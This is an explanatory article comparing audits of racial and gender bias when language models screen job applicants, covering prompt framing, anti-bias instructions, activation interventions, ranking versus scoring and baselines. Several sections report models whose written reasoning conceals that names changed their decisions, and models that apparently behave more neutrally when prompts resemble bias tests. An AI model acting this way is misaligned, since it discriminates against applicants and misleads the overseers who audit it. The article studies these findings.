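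Lerner also argues that GPT was less biased than human recruiters, because Black candidates had a disadvantage of 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 points in the 2022 field experiment. But coming first out of eight is much rarer than getting a callback, and GPT was more biased relative to these base rates. The 1.5-point gap is about an eighth of the average group's chance of coming first, while the 2.1-point gap is about a twelfth of the callback rate for White names.

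### A null result that later papers cite differently

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) adapted the 2004 field experiment to GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama. The models had to match résumés to job categories and summarise résumés for an employer. The abstract concludes: "Overall, LLMs are robust across race and gender." But the models' performance varied with pregnancy status and political affiliation.

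Later papers describe the result from Veldanda and colleagues in incompatible ways. Gaebler and colleagues cite it as finding disparities in the opposite direction to their own, which would mean a bias in favour of White or male names. Armstrong and colleagues cite it as finding relatively small disparities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions an audit, almost certainly this one, that found no gender or racial bias but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Only this last description matches what Veldanda and colleagues concluded. Their detailed results may show small differences, but the paper should not count as evidence that GPT-3.5 favoured White or male names.

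The salary paper adds that this audit used the 0613 snapshot, and that another audit of the same snapshot found extensive racial and gender bias. This other audit may be *Computer says 'no'*, which also tested 0613. If so, the two audits gave the same snapshot very different tasks. In that audit, Lippens asked in Dutch whether to interview candidates for jobs in the Netherlands. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the model was less likely to invite candidates with non-Dutch names, including White American names. This seems to be a response to foreignness more than to race.

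The tasks that Veldanda and colleagues set also gave names less chance to affect the results. It is usually clear whether a résumé belongs to a teacher or an accountant, but choosing which of several similar candidates to interview is often a close decision. A model could therefore show no bias when classifying résumés by occupation and still show bias when choosing whom to interview.

### Which differences could explain the split

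The table sets the audits side by side. It gives a snapshot only where one is known.

| Audit | Model | Task and materials | Names | Output | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 0125 | Teaching posts; real résumés and interview transcripts | 20 full names per group, from voter records; matching pronouns | Rating, 1 to 5 | Favours female and minority names |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 entry-level jobs; invented résumés built from real ones | Distinctively Black and White names | Score, 0 to 100 | Favours women; favours White men over Black men and Black women over White women |
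| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 1106 | Ten occupations; one edited sample résumé each | Four full names per group, balanced for class | Score, 1 to 100 | Almost no Black–White gap before adjustment; no significant gender gap |
| Bloomberg | GPT-3.5 | Four jobs; résumés written by GPT-4 | 100 names per group, from public records | Ranking of eight | Disfavours Black names for financial analyst; disfavours male names for human resources |
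| Veldanda and colleagues | GPT-3.5, reportedly 0613 | Matching résumés to job categories; summarising them | Racially suggestive names, as in the 2004 experiment | Category or summary | No overall race or gender bias |
| *Computer says 'no'* | GPT-3.5, 0613 | Jobs in the Netherlands; invented profiles | Dutch and non-Dutch names | Rating | Favours Dutch names |
| Iso and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 40 occupations; real résumés | Names inserted together with colleges | Score, 1 to 10 | No clear race or gender bias |
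| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Entry-level jobs; invented profiles | Lists from the two field experiments | Yes or no | Favours White and male names |

The job may explain some of the disagreement. When Bloomberg changed the job but kept the names and the form of the question, the favoured group changed too. Gaebler and colleagues tested only teaching, where most workers are women. But the job is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because An and colleagues found the advantage for women in jobs with many or few female workers, and the penalty for Black men in jobs with many or few Black workers.

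The interview transcripts are a less likely cause, since Gaebler and colleagues found the same direction without them. Small differences in wording are also unlikely to explain their result, given the checks they ran.

Gaebler et al. and Armstrong et al. tested snapshots of GPT-3.5 released about eleven weeks apart, which could account for some of the difference in their results. None of these audits ran the same design on two snapshots, so we can't tell how much the model changed between them.

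The effect of the names is just as hard to isolate. Gaebler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from names, and kept the twenty names per group that it classified most confidently. The matching pronouns and titles also made gender more conspicuous than a name alone would. Names with such a strong racial signal may suggest a lower social class, as Gaddis found. That would be expected to lower the scores of Black names, but here they scored higher. No audit in the table changed the list of names while keeping everything else the same.

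The contradiction between An and colleagues and Gao and colleagues is the hardest to explain. Both tested GPT-3.5 on invented candidates for entry-level jobs in the United States, with distinctively Black and White names. Their race results are partly compatible, since each found an advantage either for White men over Black men or for White names overall. On gender, one audit found that the model favoured women and the other found that it favoured men, and both samples are far too large for chance to be a reasonable explanation. The audits may have used different snapshots of the model, they described the candidates in different detail, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. Because the audits differed in several ways at once, the published results cannot show which difference reversed the direction. Finding out would require giving the same résumés and names to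 a single snapshot and changing only the question.

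## How company details and signs of a test change the measured bias

An auditor can also keep the model, résumés and names fixed and change only the text around them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with eight models. Under a plain prompt that warned against bias, most gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the prompt also described a real company, the gaps were as large as 12 percentage points, and any gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

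### Adding a company's careers page

Karvonen and Marks used about 120 real résumés from information technology. They made four versions of each, using names associated with Black men, Black women, White men and White women, with matching pronouns. They told the model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which told the model not to let demographic traits affect its decision.

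The realistic version of the prompt added a sentence about mid-level jobs at Meta, the job locations, and a long passage from the company's careers page. In other runs, the company was General Motors or Palantir, or the prompt said that over 200 people had applied and only about the top 10% should get through.

The table averages the published results over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points.

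| Model | Interview rate, plain prompt | Race gap, plain prompt | Interview rate, Meta text | Race gap, Meta text | Gender gap, Meta text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 for Black names | 40% | 11.6 for Black names | 6.8 for female names |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 0.7 for White names | 53% | 10.3 for Black names | 2.6 for female names |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 for Black names | 68% | 8.9 for Black names | 4.9 for female names |
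| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 for Black names | 49% | 8.4 for Black names | 2.6 for female names |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 for Black names | 59% | 6.6 for Black names | 6.1 for female names |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 for Black names | 83% | 3.8 for Black names | 2.0 for female names |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 for Black names | 80% | 2.1 for Black names | 0.3 for female names |

Each combination of model and instruction had only about 220 to 240 pairs, so a gap of 1 point amounts to two or three candidates. Chance could easily explain the small gaps under the plain prompt, but not the large ones under the Meta text. GPT-4o is one exception to the near-zero results, as it already favoured female names by 3.8 points under the plain prompt.

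With the Meta text, all 28 combinations of model and instruction favoured Black names. On gender, 25 favoured female names, one was a tie, and two favoured male names by a single candidate. Prompt framing changed the size of the effect, from near zero to large, but not its direction.

Two audits can therefore report very different gaps for one model while agreeing on whom it favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a small gap in favour of Black names under the plain prompt of the fourteen-model audit, and a gap more than twenty times as large here.

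### Stricter models have more close decisions

The Meta text also made the models stricter, which alone could widen a gap. A name can change only close decisions, and a model that interviews 40% of candidates probably makes more of those than one that interviews 87%.

We can roughly estimate how much of the change this explains. Suppose a model's judgements of the candidates follow a bell curve, and a name shifts each candidate along it by a small fixed amount. The gap is then proportional to the height of the curve at the cut-off. The curve is about 1.8 times as high at an interview rate of 40% as at 87%, so Mistral's gap should have grown from 1.9 points to about 3.5. It grew to 11.6, so the company text probably also increased the shift caused by a name.

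Strictness may also help explain how reasoning affects the racial gap. Karvonen and Marks report that the gap under the Meta text disappeared when they asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, then returned when they added the top-10% rule. For Gemini, reasoning raised the interview rate from 49% to 87% and cut the gap from 8.4 points to almost zero. With the rule added, the rate fell to 47% and the gap returned to 7.4 points in favour of Black names.

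GPT-4o fits this account less well. It still favoured Black names by 3.8 points when it gave its reasoning, and by 4.6 points under the rule. But its interview rate fell from 80% to 20%, so the relative advantage of Black names grew from about 5% to 26%.

Asking for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested anonymised résumés from Singapore and found that prompting for explanations may amplify it.

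### Whether the company text sets the direction

Praise for varied backgrounds on Meta's careers page might have led the models to favour minority candidates, so Karvonen and Marks deleted the page's section on accessibility and engagement from the prompt. Gaps of similar size remained. They also found bias in the same direction for a Palantir job in Texas and for a job at General Motors.

This makes it unlikely, but still possible, that diversity language is the full explanation. The shortened Meta text still mentioned giving people a voice and serving everyone, and the passages from the other two companies also contained language about welcoming different perspectives. The models may also have imitated how they expect large American companies to hire. A better test would include companies whose text has no such language, or companies with a reputation for the opposite preference.

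The prompts were also only partly realistic. They included a lot of detail about company culture but very little about the job, and Karvonen and Marks list the missing job descriptions as a limitation.

Other wording might have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied the language of job advertisements given to six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-White candidates.

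This is a reason not to treat the direction of the bias as fixed, though the study is only loosely comparable to name audits. Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's gender or race explicitly and found that this label was the main cause of the effect. In the main gender comparison, the job titles changed along with the wording, from posts like regional director to posts like patient care coordinator.

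### What the anti-bias instructions did

The four instructions differed considerably:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a strong warning against favouring or disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups, with a mention of legal consequences
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might exclude protected groups
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warns that a hiring system may favour one group even with good intentions

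No instruction worked best for every model. With the Meta text, Mistral's gap in favour of Black names was 4.1 points under the strong warning, compared with 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. GPT-4o's gap was smallest under the short legal reminder, at 1.3 points, compared with 7.1 under the strong warning. Gemini's gap under the strong warning was 10.8 points.

The long statement contains an explicit warning against the bias that the models showed, yet Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured Black names by 9.6 points when the prompt included it. So an employer can't assume that instructing a model to treat names equally will make it do so.

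But Karvonen and Marks published no run without an instruction, so their audit shows that large gaps can exist despite these warnings, but not how large the gaps would be without them. It also can't rule out that the instructions contribute to the preference for Black and female names, perhaps by drawing attention to race and gender.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring context. Telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the preference in any of them, but removing the name from the prompt nearly eliminated it. The instruction relies on the model to ignore information that is still in the prompt, which these models evidently did not do.

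### Removing the information inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the model's internal state instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. If a model represents race or gender, its activations should differ systematically between texts about different groups.

The intervention works as follows at each layer:

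1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios in which only the person's group differs, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u, that separates the two groups.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
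4. When the model later reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint along u, leaving everything at right angles to u unchanged.

The last step for one direction u is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the activation, v·u is its position along u, and b is the midpoint between the group averages. If the averages lie at 2 and 6, b is 4, and activations at 3 and 5 both move to 4. Karvonen and Marks applied the shift for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text.

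This requires access to the model's internals, so it was possible only with the four open models. Under the Meta text, Mistral's gap of 11.6 points in favour of Black names became 0.6 points in favour of White names. Gemma-3 12B's gap fell from 10.3 points in favour of Black names to 0.2. The largest remaining average gender gap was Mistral's, at 2.4 points in favour of women.

The result suggests that the models represent something closely tied to race and gender, and that their interview decisions depend on it. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, even when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and signalled race through membership of a university's alumni network. The intervention changed Mistral's 7.6-point preference for candidates from historically Black universities to a preference of about 1 point for those from mostly White ones.

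Subtracting the averages captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts, which makes it harder to say exactly what the direction represents. If the model also links Black-associated names to a different social class, the direction will include some of that too. Removing this information is enough to close most of the gap, but that doesn't show that the information is purely about race.

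The side effects also varied. Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points, while Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. Under the Meta text, Mistral's interview rate for Black names fell from 46% to 33%, close to its rate for White names. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose to 67% for both groups, from 59% for Black names and 48% for White names.

Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in the average interview rate mainly to the removal of bias. That explanation fits the results for Mistral, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose for every group. The gap between groups can therefore close without the model making the decisions it would have made if it had seen no names.

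### What the written reasoning left out

An employer may not notice a model's bias by reading the reasons it gives. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings with significant gaps between groups. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

Claude Sonnet 4 has been trained to reason at length before it answers. In a selective setting, its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's group, and its reasoning again contained no acknowledgement of race or gender.

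In one example, the model assessed the same military technician's application under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Its reasoning raised similar concerns about both versions, including an unpolished résumé format and a career outside the private sector. It concluded that Williams's long experience, engineering degree and leadership outweighed these concerns and answered yes, but it treated them as decisive for Baker and answered no.

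Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but chance alone would not consistently favour Black and female candidates. Someone who read only Baker's rejection would find the reason plausible and see no sign that another name might have changed the result.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* qualifies this finding. It used a résumé dataset from Karvonen and Marks and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of female and Black candidates that the models' reasoning mostly did not mention. But it signalled each group in several ways, and with some of these, many models cited race or gender too often for the bias to count as hidden. Saying that race is not a factor also counted as a mention. The lack of mentions that Karvonen and Marks found may therefore be specific to their prompts and cues.

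### Prompts that look like bias tests

A plain prompt with two near-identical candidates and a warning about discrimination resembles many published bias tests. Models may have learned from such tests, or from training based on them, to answer more neutrally when a prompt looks like one. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied this possibility. (This is a different Gao from the lead author of the fourteen-model audit.)

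Gao and Kreiss tested pronouns rather than names. They gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely the models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt gave an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One prompt said only that there was a person with the attribute, and another asked the model to complete the description while inferring the person's gender.

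The size of each change is half the sum of the absolute differences in the three pronouns' shares. If the shares of "he", "she" and "they" go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 20% and 60%, the change is (50 + 0 + 50) / 2 = 50 points. The average change was about 50 points for most models. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, although it barely affected Llama-3.1-8B.

The models shifted from "he" towards "they", while the change for "she" varied. Part of this may come from the answer options, because the printed multiple-choice template includes "she" only when the prompt doesn't mention gender, and "they" only when it does. But Gao and Kreiss also found shifts in tasks without this problem.

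Gao and Kreiss then made small edits to two published tests. In one, models had to say whether women or men were more associated with certain subjects, and they added "Gender Bias Test:" before each prompt. They tried four sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, on two sets of questions. In six of the eight comparisons, the bias score shrank but kept its direction. In the other two, both with Flan-T5-large, it reversed, for example from 0.42 in one direction to 0.10 in the other.

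The other edit, which had models infer the person's gender while completing a description, also lowered the bias scores. This is weaker evidence about the effect of signs of a test, because the edit changes the task as well as its appearance.

Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models know they are being evaluated. A model could simply have learned that text about gender bias tends to contain more neutral language. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of a more general response to tests. It found that six open models distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use, at least in some layers.

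*Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models' own values biased their answers in a task involving donations, with and without a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Adding the sentence reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. The bias was unrelated to names, but a name audit could easily use the same method.

Karvonen and Marks may have found so little bias under the plain prompt because it looked like a test, but their results count against a simple version of this explanation. The anti-bias instructions, the clearest sign of a bias test, stayed in the prompt when the gaps appeared. Adding the company text also changed much more about the prompt than its resemblance to a test. To isolate the effect of signs of a test, an auditor would have to keep the company text the same and add or remove only a statement that the prompt is a test.

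### Hiring emails in which the direction changed

The pattern of changing size and constant direction doesn't hold in every name audit. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt gave a first name but no résumé, and left the model to decide between acceptance and rejection. (Haozhe An's team is separate from the An and colleagues who had GPT-3.5 score 361,000 résumés.)

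The study used 820 templates, which combined five wordings, four statements about the applicant's qualifications and 41 job settings, and 300 names from six groups. A simple classifier then sorted over 2 million emails into acceptances and rejections. Depending on the model, the overall acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Hispanic men often had the lowest acceptance rate, but the most favoured group varied by model.

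For Llama2-13b, the direction between Black and White names depended on what the prompt said about qualifications. The table gives its acceptance rates.

| Stated qualification | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 33.0% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 31.9% |
| Highly qualified | 62.7% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Somewhat qualified | 37.2% | 33.1% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
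| Not qualified | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The model favoured Black names by about 1.5 points on average when the prompt didn't describe the applicant's qualifications, but favoured White names by about 3.6 points when the prompt described the applicant as somewhat qualified. The model, names and jobs were the same, and each average covers tens of thousands of emails, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

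Among White names, Mistral-7b favoured women by 0.8 points when the prompt gave no qualification, but men by 9.9 points when the applicant was somewhat qualified. It accepted highly qualified applicants almost 99% of the time, so few of those decisions can have been close, and all six groups were within 1 point of each other.

These reversals show that prompt framing can change the direction of the measured bias, at least for some older models given very little information about the applicant. Haozhe An and colleagues chose such bare prompts to isolate the effect of the name. The same change of wording might have less effect when a model has a full résumé. The models Karvonen and Marks tested were also newer. Either difference could explain why the direction held in their audit.

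### Why some audits survived rewording

Other audits seem much less sensitive to the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's bias kept the same direction after they reworded their prompt and added an instruction against discrimination. This is a fair objection to the claim that audit results depend on minor details of wording.

But most of the changes Gaebler and colleagues made preserved the task and the relevant information. Unlike a paraphrase, a careers page or a top-10% rule adds new information and can make the model far stricter, so a result that is stable across paraphrases can still change when an employer adds its own text. The direction of the bias stayed the same across Gaebler and colleagues' checks, which is also consistent with Karvonen and Marks's findings, since the models favoured female and Black candidates throughout both audits.

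The form of the answer may also matter. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating, which can show a small effect of the name for every candidate, while Karvonen and Marks asked a yes-or-no question, where a small effect changes the answer only if the decision is close.

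## How the form of the question and the occupation change the result

A model can score two candidates almost equally and still favour one group when it has to choose between them. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found this with 22 models and 70 professions. Every model favoured female names when it saw two candidates together and picked one, but the advantage was negligible when the models rated one candidate at a time.

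### Choosing between two candidates

Rozado used 13 of the models to write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession. Each test paired two CVs for the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked the model which candidate suited the job better. The model then compared the same two CVs in a new conversation, with the names swapped. Across about 30,700 valid decisions, the models chose the candidate with the female name 56.9% of the time.

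A model that judges only the CVs will pick the same CV when the names are swapped, so each gender wins once. Only pairs in which the same gender wins twice can move the total away from 50%. If f is the share of pairs in which the female name wins twice, and m is the share in which the male name does, female names win 1/2 + (f − m)/2 of all choices. A result of 56.9% means that f was 13.8 percentage points larger than m.

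Rozado argues that comparing candidates side by side reveals biases that individual scoring hides. This is plausible, because two good CVs may both score 8 out of 10, but a model asked to choose between them must pick one. Suppose the difference in quality between two CVs, as the model judges it, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. A bonus of 0.09 points for female names, which most people would consider negligible on a ten-point scale, would then lead the model to choose the female candidate 56.9% of the time.

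So both results could come from one weak preference. But putting a man's name next to a woman's could also make gender more noticeable and strengthen the preference itself. We can't tell from Rozado's results which happened.

### Why the order of the candidates must be balanced

Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 65% of the time. If the auditor always lists the woman first, the model appears to favour women by 30 percentage points (65% to 35%). If the auditor always lists the man first, the same model appears to favour men by 30 points.

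Rozado's swap prevents this error because the female name comes first in one version of each pair and second in the other. Shuffling the order at random also works if there are enough pairs.

Balancing the order of the names does not stop it from affecting the model's choices, and a strong preference for the first position can make the effect of a name look small. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open models which of two first names fitted a sentence best. The odds that Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, would choose the name listed first were about 22 to 1. Those odds were about 1.55 times as high when the more typically male name was listed second.

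In a model with no preference for either position, that factor would raise the first-listed name's share from 50% to 61%. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raises the share from 95.7% to 97.2%. The name has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the gap in percentage points is much smaller in Phi-3.5-mini because position already determines nearly every choice.

### Scoring and ranking with the same models

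*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared individual scoring with ranking in five models. It used real résumés from ten fields, altered to signal race or gender through a name or other details, such as activities. Each model scored the résumés one at a time. It also ranked them in groups of five, with one résumé for each racial group, and in pairs of one man's and one woman's.

The table shows the average gaps. Rank 1 is the best, and the ranking columns show how many places better a group ranked.

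| Model | Race gap in scores | Race gap in ranking | Gender gap in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.2 places for Black candidates | 0.35 places for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 points for Black candidates | 1.5 places for Black candidates | 0.50 places for women |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.04 points for White candidates | 0.5 places for White candidates | 0.26 places for men |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.02 points for White candidates | 0.9 places for White candidates | 0.78 places for men |
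| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 points for White candidates | 0.2 places for Black candidates | 0.24 places for women |

(The race gaps compare only Black and White candidates. GPT-4o's two gender ranks average less than 1.5, which is impossible in a complete ranking of two, so at least one of them is wrong.)

GPT-4o-mini gave Black and White candidates almost identical scores, but when asked to rank candidates instead, it placed Black candidates much higher. Llama 3.3 gave Native American candidates the highest scores of the five racial groups and Asian candidates the lowest, but it ranked Asian candidates best and Native American candidates worst.

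However, the ranking test is less well controlled than Rozado's. Wen and colleagues made the résumés that were ranked together from different originals, so that the model would not see near-copies, but they did not give each résumé every identity in turn. If the stronger originals carried one identity more often, that group would rank higher regardless of any effect of the names. All five models ranked Native American candidates last, which may be a sign of this imbalance. The paper's main text also doesn't mention shuffling the order of the candidates.

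The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are hard to reconcile otherwise. An average rank of 1.11 for men implies that the model put the man first in about 89% of the pairs. Rozado also tested the model and found that it significantly favoured women. Rozado's result on gender is more convincing, because swapping the names on the same CVs rules out differences in CV quality.

Other ranking methods don't involve a question. Rozado cites an audit of text-embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers that software can compare. In that audit, the models favoured White-associated names.

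### Preferring female and White names together

The test by Bhetwal and colleagues also helps separate race from gender. They wrote 30 sentences with a blank for the name, about things like filling out taxes, celebrating a 45th birthday or starting high school. They drew the names from US lists of popular baby names from the 1980s and 2010s and asked each model 60,000 times which of two names fitted better, with the order shuffled.

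All five models in the published results preferred less typically male names. When the more typically male name moved to second place, the odds of choosing the first name rose by a factor of between 1.28 and 2.20. Only three of the models leaned towards White-associated names in Bhetwal and colleagues' table, although the paper concludes that all of them did. The equivalent factor in favour of the more White-associated name was between 1.12 and 1.21 for Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral-7B. Llama and Gemma leaned very slightly the other way.

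A model can therefore favour female names and White-associated names at the same time. Most of the later models in the fourteen-model audit also favoured female names, but they favoured Black-associated names over White-associated ones, so a model's gender preference is a poor predictor of its racial preference.

Bhetwal and colleagues measured which name seemed to fit a sentence, and a name that fits doesn't always get a better outcome. Mistral-7B, for example, leaned towards female names more than usual in a sentence about a recent fight with a spouse. Most of the sentences described nothing a person would want or fear. The study shows that associations with race and gender can point in different directions, but it can't show which applicants these models would select for a job.

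### Favourable and unfavourable decisions

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) tested directly whether it matters if being chosen is good or bad for the person. Rozado asked 20 models to pick one of two people described in a short profile. In some scenarios, the chosen person got a promotion, a university place or a loan. In others, the chosen person lost a job, faced eviction or took the blame for a failed project. Rozado then swapped the gender labels and asked again.

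In the favourable scenarios, most models picked women slightly more often than men. In the unfavourable ones, they picked men and women about equally.

The models may tend both to name the woman when they have to choose and to favour outcomes that protect women. These tendencies would add up in favourable decisions and cancel in unfavourable ones. Neither fits this pattern alone, because the first would have led the models to pick women more often for layoffs and evictions, and the second would have led them to pick men. Another possibility is that the models are more careful when a decision harms someone. Whatever the explanation, audits of promotions and layoffs could reach different conclusions about the same model.

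The profiles indicated gender both through the name and in a separate field. Without that field, the advantage for women shrank but didn't disappear. The results on ethnicity were much weaker. Most models showed no significant difference in favourable scenarios. All the models together showed an extremely small difference, which disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. In favourable scenarios, most models again preferred the person listed first.

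The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published this report, whereas Rozado's CV study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The institute takes part in political arguments about preferences for women and minorities, so readers may reasonably want independent confirmation. Several audits by other teams also found an advantage for women in favourable decisions, but the evidence for the contrast with unfavourable decisions comes only from this report.

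### Occupations with opposite gaps

Opposite gaps can cancel out when results are combined across occupations, as the race gaps for men and women partly did in An and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5. A November 2026 study in PNAS, publicised by Bocconi University, found that language models reproduce the existing division between men's and women's jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or about 60 for each combination of model and occupation, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The researchers measured bias in the writing separately from bias in the later screening.

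The average gender gap in screening scores across all occupations was close to zero, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

Two invented occupations show how this can happen:

| Occupation | Average score, female names | Average score, male names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 68 | 72 | 4 points for male names |
| Nurse | 81 | 77 | 4 points for female names |
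| Both, in equal numbers | 74.5 | 74.5 | none |

An auditor who reported only the last row would conclude that the model treats men and women equally, although it does not do so in either occupation. The mix of jobs also changes the average gap, even when the model treats each applicant exactly as before. With three nursing applications for every electrician application, the average gap is (3 × 4 − 4) / 4, or 2 points in favour of female names. With the opposite mix, it is 2 points in favour of male names.

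Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with more than 14,000 invented CVs for six kinds of job in Mexico. They switched the candidate's name and stated gender and kept the rest of each CV the same. Women applying for traditionally masculine jobs, such as truck driver, scored higher when the CV presented them as men, and men applying for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when it presented them as women.

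Occupation can't explain all of the disagreement between audits, though. Rozado, like An and colleagues, found a preference for female names across a wide range of jobs.

These results are compatible with those of the PNAS study if a model can have a general preference for women and also favour whichever gender is typical of the job. Suppose the typical gender gets a 4-point advantage and women get a further 6 points in every job. Women would then lead by 10 points as nurses and by 2 points as electricians. Without the general preference, they would lead by 4 points as nurses and trail by 4 points as electricians. No audit has yet separated the two effects in this way, but testing this would be fairly easy.

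The PNAS study also found that models recommended different salaries for men and women, in line with real gaps in each occupation. According to El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos*, this happened when the application stated the person's gender. The effect was weaker when the model had to infer gender from a name, and it varied by model.

The study also found gender differences in the résumés that models wrote, which a name audit can't detect because it keeps the text of the résumé fixed. Résumés written for women had 19.4% fewer terms about physical traits than those for men and 31.1% more about language skills. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81% of the time. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate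 from the writing of the résumé to the screening. Someone who gets a weaker résumé from one model could be at a disadvantage even if the model that screens it ignores names.

### Comparing with a résumé that has no name

The size and direction of a gap also depend on what the auditor compares each group with. Most name audits compare one group's names with another's. Others compare each group with a version of the résumé that signals no group, which can give a very different impression.

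In *FAIRE*, Llama 3.3 gave the original résumés an average score of 4.76. Versions altered to suggest an Asian candidate scored 0.36 points lower, Black versions 0.35 lower and White versions 0.30 lower. Most of the apparent penalty for Asian and Black candidates therefore came from altering the résumé at all, since they scored only 0.06 and 0.05 points below White candidates. Wen and colleagues describe the 0.36 and 0.35 drops as a significant bias against those two groups.

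In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) deliberately included a nameless control, with the words "Name Redacted" in place of the name. Webster wrote three résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a good one for a human resources manager, and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. Each went to 13 versions of free chatbots under 18 names, three for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. The chatbots rated the candidate from 1 to 100.

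Three of the results show how much the comparison matters:

| Chatbot and résumé | Black women, compared with no name | White men, compared with no name | Black women, compared with White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud prevention | 20.8 lower | 21.4 lower | 0.6 higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4, human resources | 4.1 higher | 4.4 higher | 0.3 lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, human resources | 6.0 lower | 14.9 lower | 8.9 higher |

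In the first row, an auditor using the nameless control would report a severe penalty for Black women, while one comparing them with White men would report almost no difference. In the second row, comparison with the control suggests that Claude favours Black women, although Claude rated them slightly below White men. In the third row, comparison with the control suggests a large bias against Black women, while comparison with White men suggests a large bias in their favour. Each figure comes from only nine ratings per group, so the small differences mean little.

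Webster takes results like the first row as evidence that including a person's name can lower a rating. But the words "Name Redacted" could equally have raised the rating of the nameless application. They may make it look like part of an anonymous hiring process, or like a test, and a model could respond to that. An employer can use a nameless control to see how scores would change if the company hid names, but the control isn't a neutral baseline for measuring bias against a group.

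Rozado found a related problem when trying to remove gender from pairwise choice. When "Candidate A" replaced the male name and "Candidate B" the female name, several models slightly preferred Candidate A. This would have looked like a preference for men, although the prompt no longer indicated gender. When each label replaced male and female names equally often, the models chose the two genders equally.

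A model may show no gap between names because it barely distinguishes between candidates, rather than because it is fair. Such a model is of little use to an employer. On the finance and human resources résumés, Grok 3 gave Webster's nameless control and nearly all the named versions the same score. But when Webster submitted the wrong résumés for the human resources job, Grok rated the fraud-prevention candidate 92, the same as the suitable candidate, and the finance candidate 89. ChatGPT's standard version gave the suitable candidate 83 and the other two 61 and 24.

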